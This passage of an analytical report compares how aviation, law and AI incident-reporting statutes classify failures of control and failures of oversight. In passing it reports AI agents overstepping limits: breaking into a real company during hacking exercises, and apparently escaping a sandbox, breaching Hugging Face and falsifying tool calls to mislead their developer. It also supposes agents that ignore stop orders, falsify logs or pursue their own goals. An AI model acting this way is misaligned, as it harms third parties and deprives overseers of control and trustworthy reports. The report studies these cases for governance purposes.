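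A crash is also classified as controlled flight into terrain regardless of who was to blame. The official accident report on the Erebus crash held the captain mainly responsible for descending when he was unsure of his position, while a later royal commission blamed the airline for changing the route without telling him.

CFIT and LOC-I exclude each other by rule. If the crew lost control before the impact, the accident is LOC-I and not CFIT, regardless of what the crew could see. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings stalled. The aircraft fell for more than three minutes before it hit the sea, and French investigators found that the crew never recognised the stall. Control and awareness both failed, but of the two categories only LOC-I can apply. A count of CFIT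 accidents therefore excludes cases in which a crew with poor awareness also lost control, and understates how often crews misread their situation.

Apart from exclusions like this one, the taxonomy allows several categories for one accident. If an engine fails and the crew then loses control, the accident belongs under both powerplant failure and LOC-I. This helps accident prevention, because an engineer who studies engine failures and a trainer who studies stalls will both find the case. It is less convenient for statistics, because an accident with two categories appears twice in the totals. Boeing's annual summary of jet accidents uses the single principal category that CAST assigns to each fatal accident, so that each death is counted only once.

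### Lost links and fly-aways

A drone's pilot is on the ground and depends on radio for both control and view. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) air traffic glossary describes an uplink that carries commands to the aircraft and a downlink that returns its status to the pilot. These links are a physical version of the distinction between controllability and observability, since either can fail while the other works.

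However, the FAA's terms for drone incidents do not separate lost control from lost view. A "lost link" occurs when the control link fails, or the pilot cannot control the aircraft, and the drone then performs a predictable or planned manoeuvre, such as returning to its launch point. A "fly-away" begins in the same way, but the drone does not behave predictably or as planned. The two terms differ in how the drone behaves after control fails, and neither indicates whether the pilot could still see the drone's position.

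This choice makes sense for air traffic controllers, because if they know where a drone will go, they can keep other aircraft out of its way even if they can't command it. In a fly-away, they can't predict its path. The same distinction could be useful for AI agents. An agent that loses contact with its operator and suspends its work, as its instructions require, is much less dangerous than one that carries on with a task of its own choosing. Both cases are failures of control, but only the second agent has also gone outside its sanctioned scope.

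### What each coding rule gains and loses

The table below counts MITRE's ten entries under three rules to show how much the choice of rule affects the count. The first row applies aviation's rule for LOC-I and CFIT, under which each event gets one label and control takes precedence. The second applies the grid's joint trigger without its time limit, and the third applies every label that fits.

| Rule | Result for the same ten entries |
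|---|---|
| One label each, with control taking precedence | 6 control, 4 view |
| One joint trigger | 10 control or view |
| Every label that applies | 6 control, 9 view |

The third row shows that view fails more often than control. The first row suggests the reverse only because its rule counts the five mixed cases solely as losses of control. That rule becomes more misleading as the two failures occur together more often.

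Exclusive labels count each event once, so the category totals add up to the number of events, and a clear order of precedence reduces disagreement between coders. These labels work best when mixed cases are rare or when one failure makes the other unimportant. Neither condition seems to hold for the 2003 blackout, in which the hidden loss of view explains why the operators did not use the control they had.

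A joint trigger is best suited to the first hours of an emergency. A control-room supervisor may know that the screens are frozen without knowing whether commands still get through. Under the joint rule she can report at once, and uncertainty about which category covers an event can't leave it unreported. The drawback comes later, when the reports are used to track trends. If losses of monitoring doubled over five years while losses of control fell by the same number, the total would stay the same and would not show that operators needed better displays.

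Using every label that applies keeps the most information. An analyst who has the labels for each event can reproduce the counts under both of the other rules, but cannot recover the full set of labels from either of those. Publishing only the totals would lose this advantage. From the totals of 6 and 9 alone, the number of mixed cases could be anything from zero to six. The overlap can be calculated as five (6 + 9 − 10) only because there are ten entries altogether.

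This rule is also the hardest for coders to apply, and the three codings of Norsk Hydro suggest how much their results can differ. Clear definitions would help, particularly on whether manual operation counts as control and whether a deliberate shutdown counts as a loss. An operator can also use different rules for different purposes. The Department of Energy uses the joint trigger to decide whether a company must report, and its form then collects some of the detail separately, though the form's impact boxes would need to separate the two failures more cleanly.

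None of the three rules records which failure came first. The 2003 blackout would get both labels, but so would an event in which operators watched the grid collapse and then lost their displays when the control room lost power. Better alarms might have helped in the 2003 blackout but would have made no difference in the other event. Recording a start time for each failure, such as 14:14 for loss of view and 16:06 for loss of control, would distinguish the two events and show how long the operators had to act.

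The labels also need a value for missing information. The CAST/ICAO taxonomy has an "unknown or undetermined" category for accidents with too little evidence to classify, including those in which the aircraft disappears. MITRE's catalogue marks only the labels that apply, so a blank can mean that view was never lost or that nobody checked. This ambiguity matters more for lost view than for lost control, because the people who could report a loss of view may not have noticed it.

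## How law separates exceeding authority from failing to supervise

Courts usually consider separately whether one person exceeded their authority and whether another supervised them badly, because they have to decide who pays for a failure or goes to prison for it. If a clerk makes a forbidden payment, he has broken his instructions, and a manager who never looked at the accounts may have broken a duty of her own. A court can hold either of them liable without the other.

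In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Judges developed the rules for people such as clerks, bus drivers and company directors, and scholars disagree about how far those rules can apply to AI agents.

### Authority and the scope of employment

The main rules of American agency law appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which is not legislation but which courts often follow. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority for an act if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants him to do it. Suppose the office manager employs a clerk instead of an AI agent and tells him to pay invoices of up to €500. The clerk has actual authority to pay €300 but not €5,000. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), authority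 can also be implied from the agent's position, from custom, or from what is reasonably incidental to an express instruction, so the manager doesn't have to tell the clerk that he may log in to the bank.

This test depends on what the clerk reasonably believes, so it can give a different answer from the test of an AI agent's sanctioned scope. If the manager revokes the clerk's authority, the revocation takes effect only when the clerk has notice of it, so a clerk who never receives the message still has authority to make his next payment. If an AI agent misses the same message, control has failed, because the operator could not stop it. The tests suit different purposes, since a court has to be fair to the clerk, while an incident record only has to show whether the operator's direction took effect.

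An agent who exceeds his authority can still bind the principal. If the firm has led a supplier to reasonably believe that the clerk may place orders of any size, the clerk has apparent authority and his order binds the firm. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that principals trying to escape liability typically argue that the person was never their agent or acted outside his authority. An operator who announces that its AI agent did something unauthorised may therefore be both describing a failure of control and preparing a defence. An assessor should check such a statement against the agent's instructions.

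Employers can also owe compensation to strangers whom their employees injure, even if the employers did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability depends on the scope of employment, which is usually wider than actual authority. Case Judgments' *Joel v Morison (1834)* recounts the classic English case, in which a servant was carelessly driving his master's horse and cart when an accident happened on a public highway. The master's witnesses testified that the cart did not normally go to that part of London. The judge, Baron Parke, told the jury that a master is liable if his servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is on a "frolic of his own", the phrase that gave the exception its name. The jury found the master liable.

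Under the modern rule in section 7.07 of the Restatement, employees act within the scope of employment when they perform assigned work or engage in conduct subject to the employer's control. An act falls outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

A supervisor's permission does not necessarily bring an employee's trip within the scope of employment. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, a collection for law students, includes a 1979 case in which a carpenter in Wyoming left work to deposit his pay cheque and had a collision on the way back. His supervisor had agreed to the trip, but the court held that it was outside the scope of his employment because it served only the carpenter. In a 1994 case from Utah, a security guard collided with a motorcycle while fetching soup from a café across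 the street. The court held that a jury could reasonably find that her trip was within the scope of her employment, partly because her employer may have tacitly accepted such trips and expected guards to eat at their posts.

### Liability for forbidden acts

An employer can be liable for an act it expressly forbade. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the path of a competitor's. The company had given its drivers a card saying they "must not on any account race with or obstruct another omnibus". It was still liable, because the jury accepted that the driver had obstructed the other bus for the company's purposes.

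A century later, another London bus company won a similar case in the Court of Appeal, *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973). A bus parked behind another was blocking it from leaving a garage, and the driver of the blocked bus asked his conductor to find an engineer to move the one behind. The conductor, who had never driven a bus and knew he was forbidden to, tried to move it himself and crushed the driver between two buses. The judges relied on an earlier distinction between prohibitions that limit the sphere of employment and prohibitions that only govern conduct within it. The ban on racing only governed how drivers did their job, whereas the ban on conductors driving put driving outside the conductor's job.

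The result depends on how broadly a court describes the job. The injured man's barrister argued that a conductor's work was to help get the bus on the road, in which case the ban would only have governed how he did it. The court preferred the narrower description in the company's rule book. Lord Justice Megaw reached this conclusion with some regret, because he thought it odd that an employer could be liable for an employee who was defrauding it but not for one who was trying to do its work.

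The UK Supreme Court drew the outer limit more recently, in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, had a grudge against his employer. Morrisons gave him the payroll data of its entire workforce to pass on to its external auditors. He did so, but kept a copy and later published it online. The court unanimously reversed two lower courts and held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable. Skelton's job had given him the opportunity, but he was pursuing a personal vendetta, not his employer's business. A briefing on the case by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard connects this reasoning with the old frolic rule.

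If courts treated the invoice agent as an employee, its €5,000 payment would probably be within the scope of its employment, because paying invoices is its job and the €500 limit governs how it does that job. The payment would still be a failure of control, so a coder should not infer "outside the scope of employment" from "outside the sanctioned scope", or the reverse. The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking exercises are harder to classify because the answer depends on how the model's job is defined. If the job was to attack whatever the model took to be the target, the break-ins were within its scope but badly done, whereas if the job was to attack a fictional company, breaking into a real one was outside its scope.

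### The duty to keep the principal informed

The Restatement also sets out an agent's duties to the principal. Under section 8.09, agents must act only within their actual authority and comply with the principal's lawful instructions. Under section 8.11, they must also make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that they know or should know, if they have reason to know that the principal would want those facts or if the facts are material to their work. They need not reveal facts if doing so would breach a superior duty to someone else.

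Other legal sources separate the duties in the same way. *Section 2020* of the California Civil Code requires agents to use ordinary diligence to keep their principals informed. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Duties of Agents and Principals* lists obedience, informing the principal and keeping proper records of money as three separate duties.

A clerk who pays a €300 invoice and deliberately says nothing may have breached section 8.11 but not section 8.09, unless his instructions also required him to report. If he pays €5,000 and tells the manager at once, he has breached section 8.09 only.

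This resembles the distinction between failures of control and failures of oversight, but the duty to inform falls on the agent, so it covers the agent's silence or concealment but not the principal's inattention. If the clerk sends his notice to the agreed mailbox and the manager never opens it, the clerk has done what section 8.11 requires, but oversight has still failed.

The law can also treat the manager's firm as knowing things that nobody told it. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement, courts generally attribute to the principal any facts the agent knows that are material to his duties, unless the agent is acting against the principal's interests for his own purposes or someone else's. The rule protects outsiders, who might otherwise suffer because a firm's employees don't talk to each other. It also means that a judgment that a company "knew" something is not evidence that a responsible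 person had observed it.

### Command responsibility

Military commanders can be guilty of war crimes they neither ordered nor took part in. Prosecutors must prove separately that the commander controlled the troops and that he knew, or was at fault for not knowing, what they were doing.

The leading case concerned Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards murdered and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. In 1998 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out three requirements for holding a superior liable for subordinates' crimes. The accused must have been the superior of those who committed the crimes. He must have known, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit the crimes or had done so. And he must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish those responsible.

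The first element depends on effective control, which the tribunal defined as the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Formal rank is not enough. The tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić, who had in practice commanded the camp, but acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a coordinator of local forces, because he had no such authority over the camp and its guards. The appeal judges upheld this acquittal in 2001 and rejected the prosecution's argument that substantial influence was enough.

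In an AI incident record, an operator's inability to stop an agent counts as a failure of control. In criminal law, the ability to stop or punish the troops is an element of the commander's crime, so a commander who could do neither is acquitted, although he may still answer for his own acts. This is reasonable, because it would be unjust to imprison somebody for failing to do the impossible. The same rule would be perverse for operators of AI agents, because it would hold them less responsible for less controllable agents.

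The appeal judges also explained that a superior has "reason to know" if information available to him would have put him on notice, such as a report that some of his soldiers are violent or were drinking before a mission. He need not have read the information, so a manager with an unopened mailbox full of payment notices would have had reason to know about them. But the judges declined to punish a superior merely for neglecting to find out, so a commander who arranged no reports at all might escape punishment.

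Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, partly closes this gap. A military commander is liable if he knew or "should have known" of the crimes, and in 2009 the court's pre-trial judges held that this standard includes a duty to take steps to find out. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, so a general might be convicted for an ordinary failure of oversight when a minister would not be.

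The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba depended on the remaining element, whether the commander took all reasonable measures. Bemba led a Congolese militia whose soldiers murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. In 2016 the trial judges found that he had effective control, knew of the crimes and failed to take all reasonable measures. They sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had misjudged what he could reasonably have done as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. They also held that many of the criminal acts fell outside the charges.

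The majority did not need to decide whether he had control or knowledge, so the acquittal does not mean that he lacked either. The charge failed on the question of how he responded to what he knew. The same question arises when an operator sees an AI agent exceed its authority but does not press a working stop button.

### Company directors and the *Caremark* claims

Company directors can rarely watch employees themselves, so American courts consider whether they made an honest attempt to stay informed. The main rules come from Delaware, where a large share of American companies are incorporated. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate reporting system. The state's Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). It said directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any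 system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) illustrates the first route. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker in Texas, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received a series of alarming test results, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and passed inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, because compliance by managers did not show that the board had tried to monitor the company's most important risk.

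*In re Clovis Oncology*, which a lower Delaware court decided the same year, concerned the second route. A drug company's board regularly received reports on its main cancer drug. According to the complaint, the directors ignored signs in those reports that managers were overstating the trial results, and the judge let this claim proceed too.

The first route covers, for example, a firm that never set up a mailbox for payment notices, and the second covers a firm whose directors deliberately ignored the notices that arrived. The second route is broader than a failure of oversight in the narrow sense because it includes directors who read a warning and did nothing.

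Both routes require bad faith, so many failures of oversight lead to no liability. In *Stone v. Ritter*, a bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors had missed the problem, but they were not liable because they had set up a reasonable reporting system and nobody showed that they had ignored warnings from it. A court's dismissal of a *Caremark* claim is therefore weak evidence that oversight worked.

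### Two trading disasters

On 1 August 2012 software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened:

1. Knight's order router divided each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003.
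2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody retested the function.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell that they were complete.

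Knight responded to 212 small customer orders with more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, and lost over $460 million. The router was ordinary software following its code, but this was the equivalent of a failure of control because the router acted far outside the purpose for which Knight ran it and staff could not stop it for 45 minutes. One attempted repair made matters worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

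It is less obvious whether oversight failed. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The runaway trades had not yet begun, so the emails warned only of their cause. Taken alone, this would be a missed chance to prevent the trades.

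Senior staff noticed the large positions at the opening, but they saw only the total in an account that collected trades from several sources and could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the account's limit and became inaccurate under heavy traffic. The emails would have told them which system to look at, but nobody used them for this before or after the opening. These failures weaken the argument that oversight worked and only the response failed.

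Knight is therefore best classed as a mixed case. Its staff saw the effect in time but did not identify the actions causing it soon enough to stop them, although unread emails in their inboxes accurately named the faulty component. Better observation would have shortened the event, but a limit that automatically blocked orders would have stopped it even if no one had read the emails. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion.

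The SEC's market access rule covers both failures of control and failures of oversight, so the SEC did not have to decide which kind the Knight incident was. The rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. It also requires brokers to review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The SEC found violations of both kinds. Some concerned missing limits on orders, and others concerned Knight's reviews, its incomplete description of its controls and a defective certificate. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

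In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader, had built up positions of about €50 billion, far more than he was authorized to hold. He had hidden the risk by entering fictitious trades that appeared to cancel it out. The bank sold the positions within days and lost €4.9 billion.

This too was a mixed case, because control and oversight both failed, and oversight failed partly because of Kerviel's concealment. The bank's own inspectors later counted more than 70 alerts that could have exposed him, and he had talked his way out of many of them. The French authorities dealt with the two failures separately. The banking regulator fined Société Générale €4 million for weak controls, and criminal courts convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data. Kerviel said his superiors had known what he was doing, but the courts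 did not accept this as a defence. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed the bank from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss.

Banks record such events under categories from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision. Its 2006 framework treats "unauthorised activity" as a kind of internal fraud. Examples include intentionally unreported transactions and unauthorised types of transaction that cause a loss. Kerviel's trades fit both descriptions. Nobody at Knight intended to break a rule or hide anything, so its trades belong under a different heading, for failures in executing transactions, which includes the misoperation of a model or system.

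The Basel list shows that a classification can easily separate unauthorised acts from unreported ones, but both entries describe what the trader did. None of the categories covers a supervisor who ignores 70 alerts, because the list classifies losses by the event that produced them and poor supervision is only a contributing cause. The requirement of intent would also be hard to apply to AI agents. The same €5,000 payment would be internal fraud or a system error depending on what the agent meant to do, which even developers struggle to establish.

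### Proof and consequences

The burden of proof differs between these rules. A buyer who sues on a contract made through an agent must generally prove that the agent had authority, according to Open Casebook's *Agency*. An injured person must normally show that an employee acted within the scope of employment. But according to a textbook passage that the Court of Appeal quoted in the bus conductor's case, the burden shifts to the employer once the act took place in working hours, on the employer's premises and in close connection with the job.

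| Rule | Central question | Who must prove it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | Did the agent reasonably believe that the principal wanted the act? | Usually the party relying on the authority | The act binds the principal |
| Scope of employment | Was the employee doing the employer's work, even badly or against orders? | The injured person, though the burden can shift | The employer pays damages without being at fault |
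| Duty to obey (8.09) | Did the agent exceed his authority or ignore a lawful instruction? | The principal | The agent may owe the principal damages |
| Duty to inform (8.11) | Did the agent make a reasonable effort to pass on important facts? | The principal | The agent may owe the principal damages |
| Command responsibility | Did the superior have effective control and the required knowledge, and do too little? | The prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt | Prison |
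| *Caremark* | Did the directors, in bad faith, set up no reporting system or ignore the one they had? | Shareholders suing on the company's behalf | The directors pay damages to the company |
| Market access rule | Were the broker's controls and reviews reasonably designed? | The SEC, on the balance of probabilities | A penalty and an order to improve |

The burden of proof limits what can be inferred from legal outcomes. A commander who probably knew may be acquitted because the prosecutor could not prove it beyond reasonable doubt, so a dataset should not record an acquittal as "did not know". Settlements such as Knight's can overstate fault, because the company may have agreed to findings it could have contested.

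### Applying the doctrines to AI agents

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes an apparent consensus among lawyers that software is not an agent in the legal sense, and cites a comment in the Restatement that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Under this view, a program has the same legal status as a hammer, and any duties belong to the person using it. The comment applies only "at present", so it leaves room for a different rule later.

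The main objection to treating AI agents like human ones is that software has no duties of its own to break. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent agrees to be under the principal's control, while software does not. Nor can anyone sue an AI agent for damages. This especially affects doctrines that depend on a subordinate's wrongdoing. Vicarious liability normally requires that the employee committed a wrong, and command responsibility requires that the subordinates committed a crime. If software can do neither, these doctrines do not apply, however much harm the software causes.

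Some scholars think the objection is insufficient. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, notes that agency law already allows for agents who use their own judgement and even act directly against instructions. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) similarly observes that a principal may remain liable when an agent deviates from instructions. Courts could extend this liability to operators of AI agents without pretending that the software had agreed to anything.

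Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that agency law stops being useful when AI systems become hardest to control, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's authority. This is a serious problem for contracts, although apparent authority softens it. It is less serious for injuries to third parties, because an employer can be liable even for acts it expressly forbade, as the omnibus company was. The frolic rule would still cause trouble because it depends on whose purposes the employee was serving. An AI agent that breaks into a server to finish its task resembles the omnibus driver. If it broke in for some goal of its own, the operator could compare it to Skelton and deny liability, even though an agent with its own goals is presumably more dangerous.

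Kolt mentions a compromise in which the case for applying agency law grows with a system's autonomy. This fits the intuition that a capable AI agent is more than a simple tool, but a court would still have to decide how much autonomy is enough. Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems, such as agents knowing things that their principals do not. He doubts that the usual solutions will work, because penalties may not influence software and people may be unable to monitor agents that act quickly and unexpectedly. He proposes greater visibility into how AI agents operate, and liability rules for the people who design, run and use them.

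Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also reject applying the rules directly. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to prevent them. For example, an AI agent usually deals with other companies through programming interfaces, and the company that runs an interface can refuse requests that exceed set limits. This enforces the equivalent of section 8.09. For the equivalent of section 8.11, they suggest that agents explain their actions to users, before acting if possible, so that users can correct mistakes. The first measure is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the agent's obedience, while an explanation from the agent may be false.

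Courts can also avoid the question of what duties software has by ruling on the operator's duties. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. The SEC likewise did not need to consider whether Knight's router had operated contrary to instructions.

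The *Caremark* rules are the easiest to apply to AI agents, because the duty already belongs to the directors. If a company's business depends on AI agents and its board has no way of learning what they do, the board is in much the same position as Blue Bell's. If the board receives regular reports, its directors would probably escape liability, as the bank's directors did in *Stone v. Ritter*, even if the agents falsified the logs behind those reports. They could still be liable if shareholders showed that the directors knew the logs were unreliable and relied on them anyway.

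## What AI incident laws require to be reported

Incident-reporting laws require companies to tell a public authority about certain failures soon after discovering them, without waiting for a lawsuit or charges. These laws therefore largely determine what officials learn about AI agents. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), only the European Union, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Illinois followed in July. Of the 105 records on serious incident reporting in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 78 mark a missing rule.

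All these laws define reportable incidents mainly by the harm they cause. Some of the definitions include failures of control and oversight, but these failures alone rarely make an incident reportable.

### California's four kinds of incident

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The definition of a critical safety incident, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has four parts.

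| Kind of incident | What must have happened | Death or injury required? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone without authorisation accessed, changed or copied out the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm | A "catastrophic risk" materialised and caused harm. | No, if property damage exceeds $1 billion |
| Loss of control | The developer or user lost control of the model. | Yes |
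| Deception | The model deceived its developer to subvert "controls or monitoring", in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. | No |

Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, but financial damage doesn't count. If an AI agent caused a trading loss as large as Knight Capital's $460 million, the incident would meet neither the loss-of-control threshold nor the catastrophic-harm threshold. Unlike the EU's code of practice, the law doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer has to decide whether an agent that overstepped once and then stopped would qualify.

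Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that covers both controls and monitoring, and it doesn't require an injury. It excludes even plain failures of control or monitoring that involve no deception, such as an agent openly ignoring a stop order or a log breaking by accident. Deception is also reportable only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

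A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or
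- evade the control of its developer or user.

The clauses on unsupervised conduct and evading control roughly match failures of oversight and failures of control, respectively. If a criminal orders an agent to attack a bank and leaves it unattended, the agent is unsupervised but has not evaded its user's control. If engineers watch an agent attack a bank and cannot stop it, the agent has evaded control, though a lawyer could argue that it was supervised. The match is imperfect because the clause on unsupervised conduct mentions intervention as well as observation, and applies only to serious acts.

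Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the four-part definition to the Hugging Face breach. They ruled out the three kinds of incident that require actual harm. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. Outside researchers have since found falsified tool calls, which makes deception easier to argue. The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills rather than trying to provoke deception.

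Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. Agents that can escape a sandbox and hack a company seem more dangerous than agents that can't, but Arnold and Llerena point out that most capability improvements increase the potential consequences in this way. They also object that a developer may need to investigate before it can establish deception or increased risk, even though reports are meant to bring such information to light.

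### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a broader definition in its 2025 RAISE Act. A "safety incident" included a known case of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. It also included four other kinds of event, if they gave what Willkie (2025) describes as demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm: a frontier model autonomously behaving in a way no user had requested, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and unauthorised use of a model.

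Under that version, a failure of control could have been reportable without injury or deception. A failure of oversight might have been too, if a developer's monitoring counted as one of its controls. The wording about autonomous behaviour was too broad on its own, because agents constantly take steps that no user specifically requested. Whether an incident was reportable would therefore have depended almost entirely on the evidence of increased risk, and two developers could easily have judged that evidence differently.

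The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops this definition and follows California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The reporting deadline remains 72 hours. A single definition is simpler to apply for companies that operate in both states, but New York will no longer require reports of harmless autonomous behaviour unless the model also deceived its developer.

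Illinois's SB 315 makes nearly the same incidents reportable as the other two laws. Arnold and Llerena consider the three laws' definitions of a critical safety incident identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says SB 315's definitions closely track those in the other two. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in some cases. The law also requires independent audits, which could reveal failures that fall below the reporting threshold.

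The reports can be very short. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists four items for a New York report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could supply all four without stating when it noticed the incident or whether its staff could stop the agent. New York's reporting system will also accept reports from the public. This is useful because outsiders sometimes discover an incident before the developer admits to it.

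### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a water supply, to report incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's duties start in stages until 2028, so not all of them apply yet.

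Both duties cover "serious incidents", which Article 3(49) defines. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

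The EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention control, observation or concealment. An agent that injures someone while following its instructions can therefore cause a serious incident, and the provider doesn't have to decide whether it "lost control" of the agent. The threshold for harm is also far lower than California's threshold for catastrophe. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so if an agent reads personal files outside its scope, that might qualify even if nobody loses money.

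Article 73 generally requires providers to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A practical guide for companies, *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, lists shorter deadlines of ten days for a death and two days for the most severe cases. A provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

The Act covers observation and control separately from incidents, as design requirements for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires that a system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to monitor its operation and detect anomalies, and to override its output and halt it with a stop button or similar control.

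Article 14 uses "oversight" to cover both watching a system and stopping it, so a breach could involve a failure of either. A breach of Article 12 is more informative because that article concerns only records. Neither breach is a serious incident unless it leads to one of the listed harms.

The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version, which may differ from the draft, to apply from 2 August 2026. One stated aim of the draft is to help authorities identify harmful patterns early, which is difficult if providers report only after serious harm.

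Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes each incident comes from one AI system and one occurrence. Their example is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. Nobody could trace the increase to a failure in one system. The same problem arises when harm results from thousands of agents each doing something trivial.

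### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", in the words quoted by act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but sets no number of days. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, attributes limits of 15 and two days to the article. They actually come from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the Code's deadlines:

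| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline for cybersecurity breaches matters most for agents, because Article 3(49) does not list such breaches as a separate kind of harm. The Code also calls for much more detail than the American laws do. A report must include the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events and an analysis of the causes. The list omits the date the provider discovered the incident, although The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the deadlines run from the moment of awareness.

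### The German wiki

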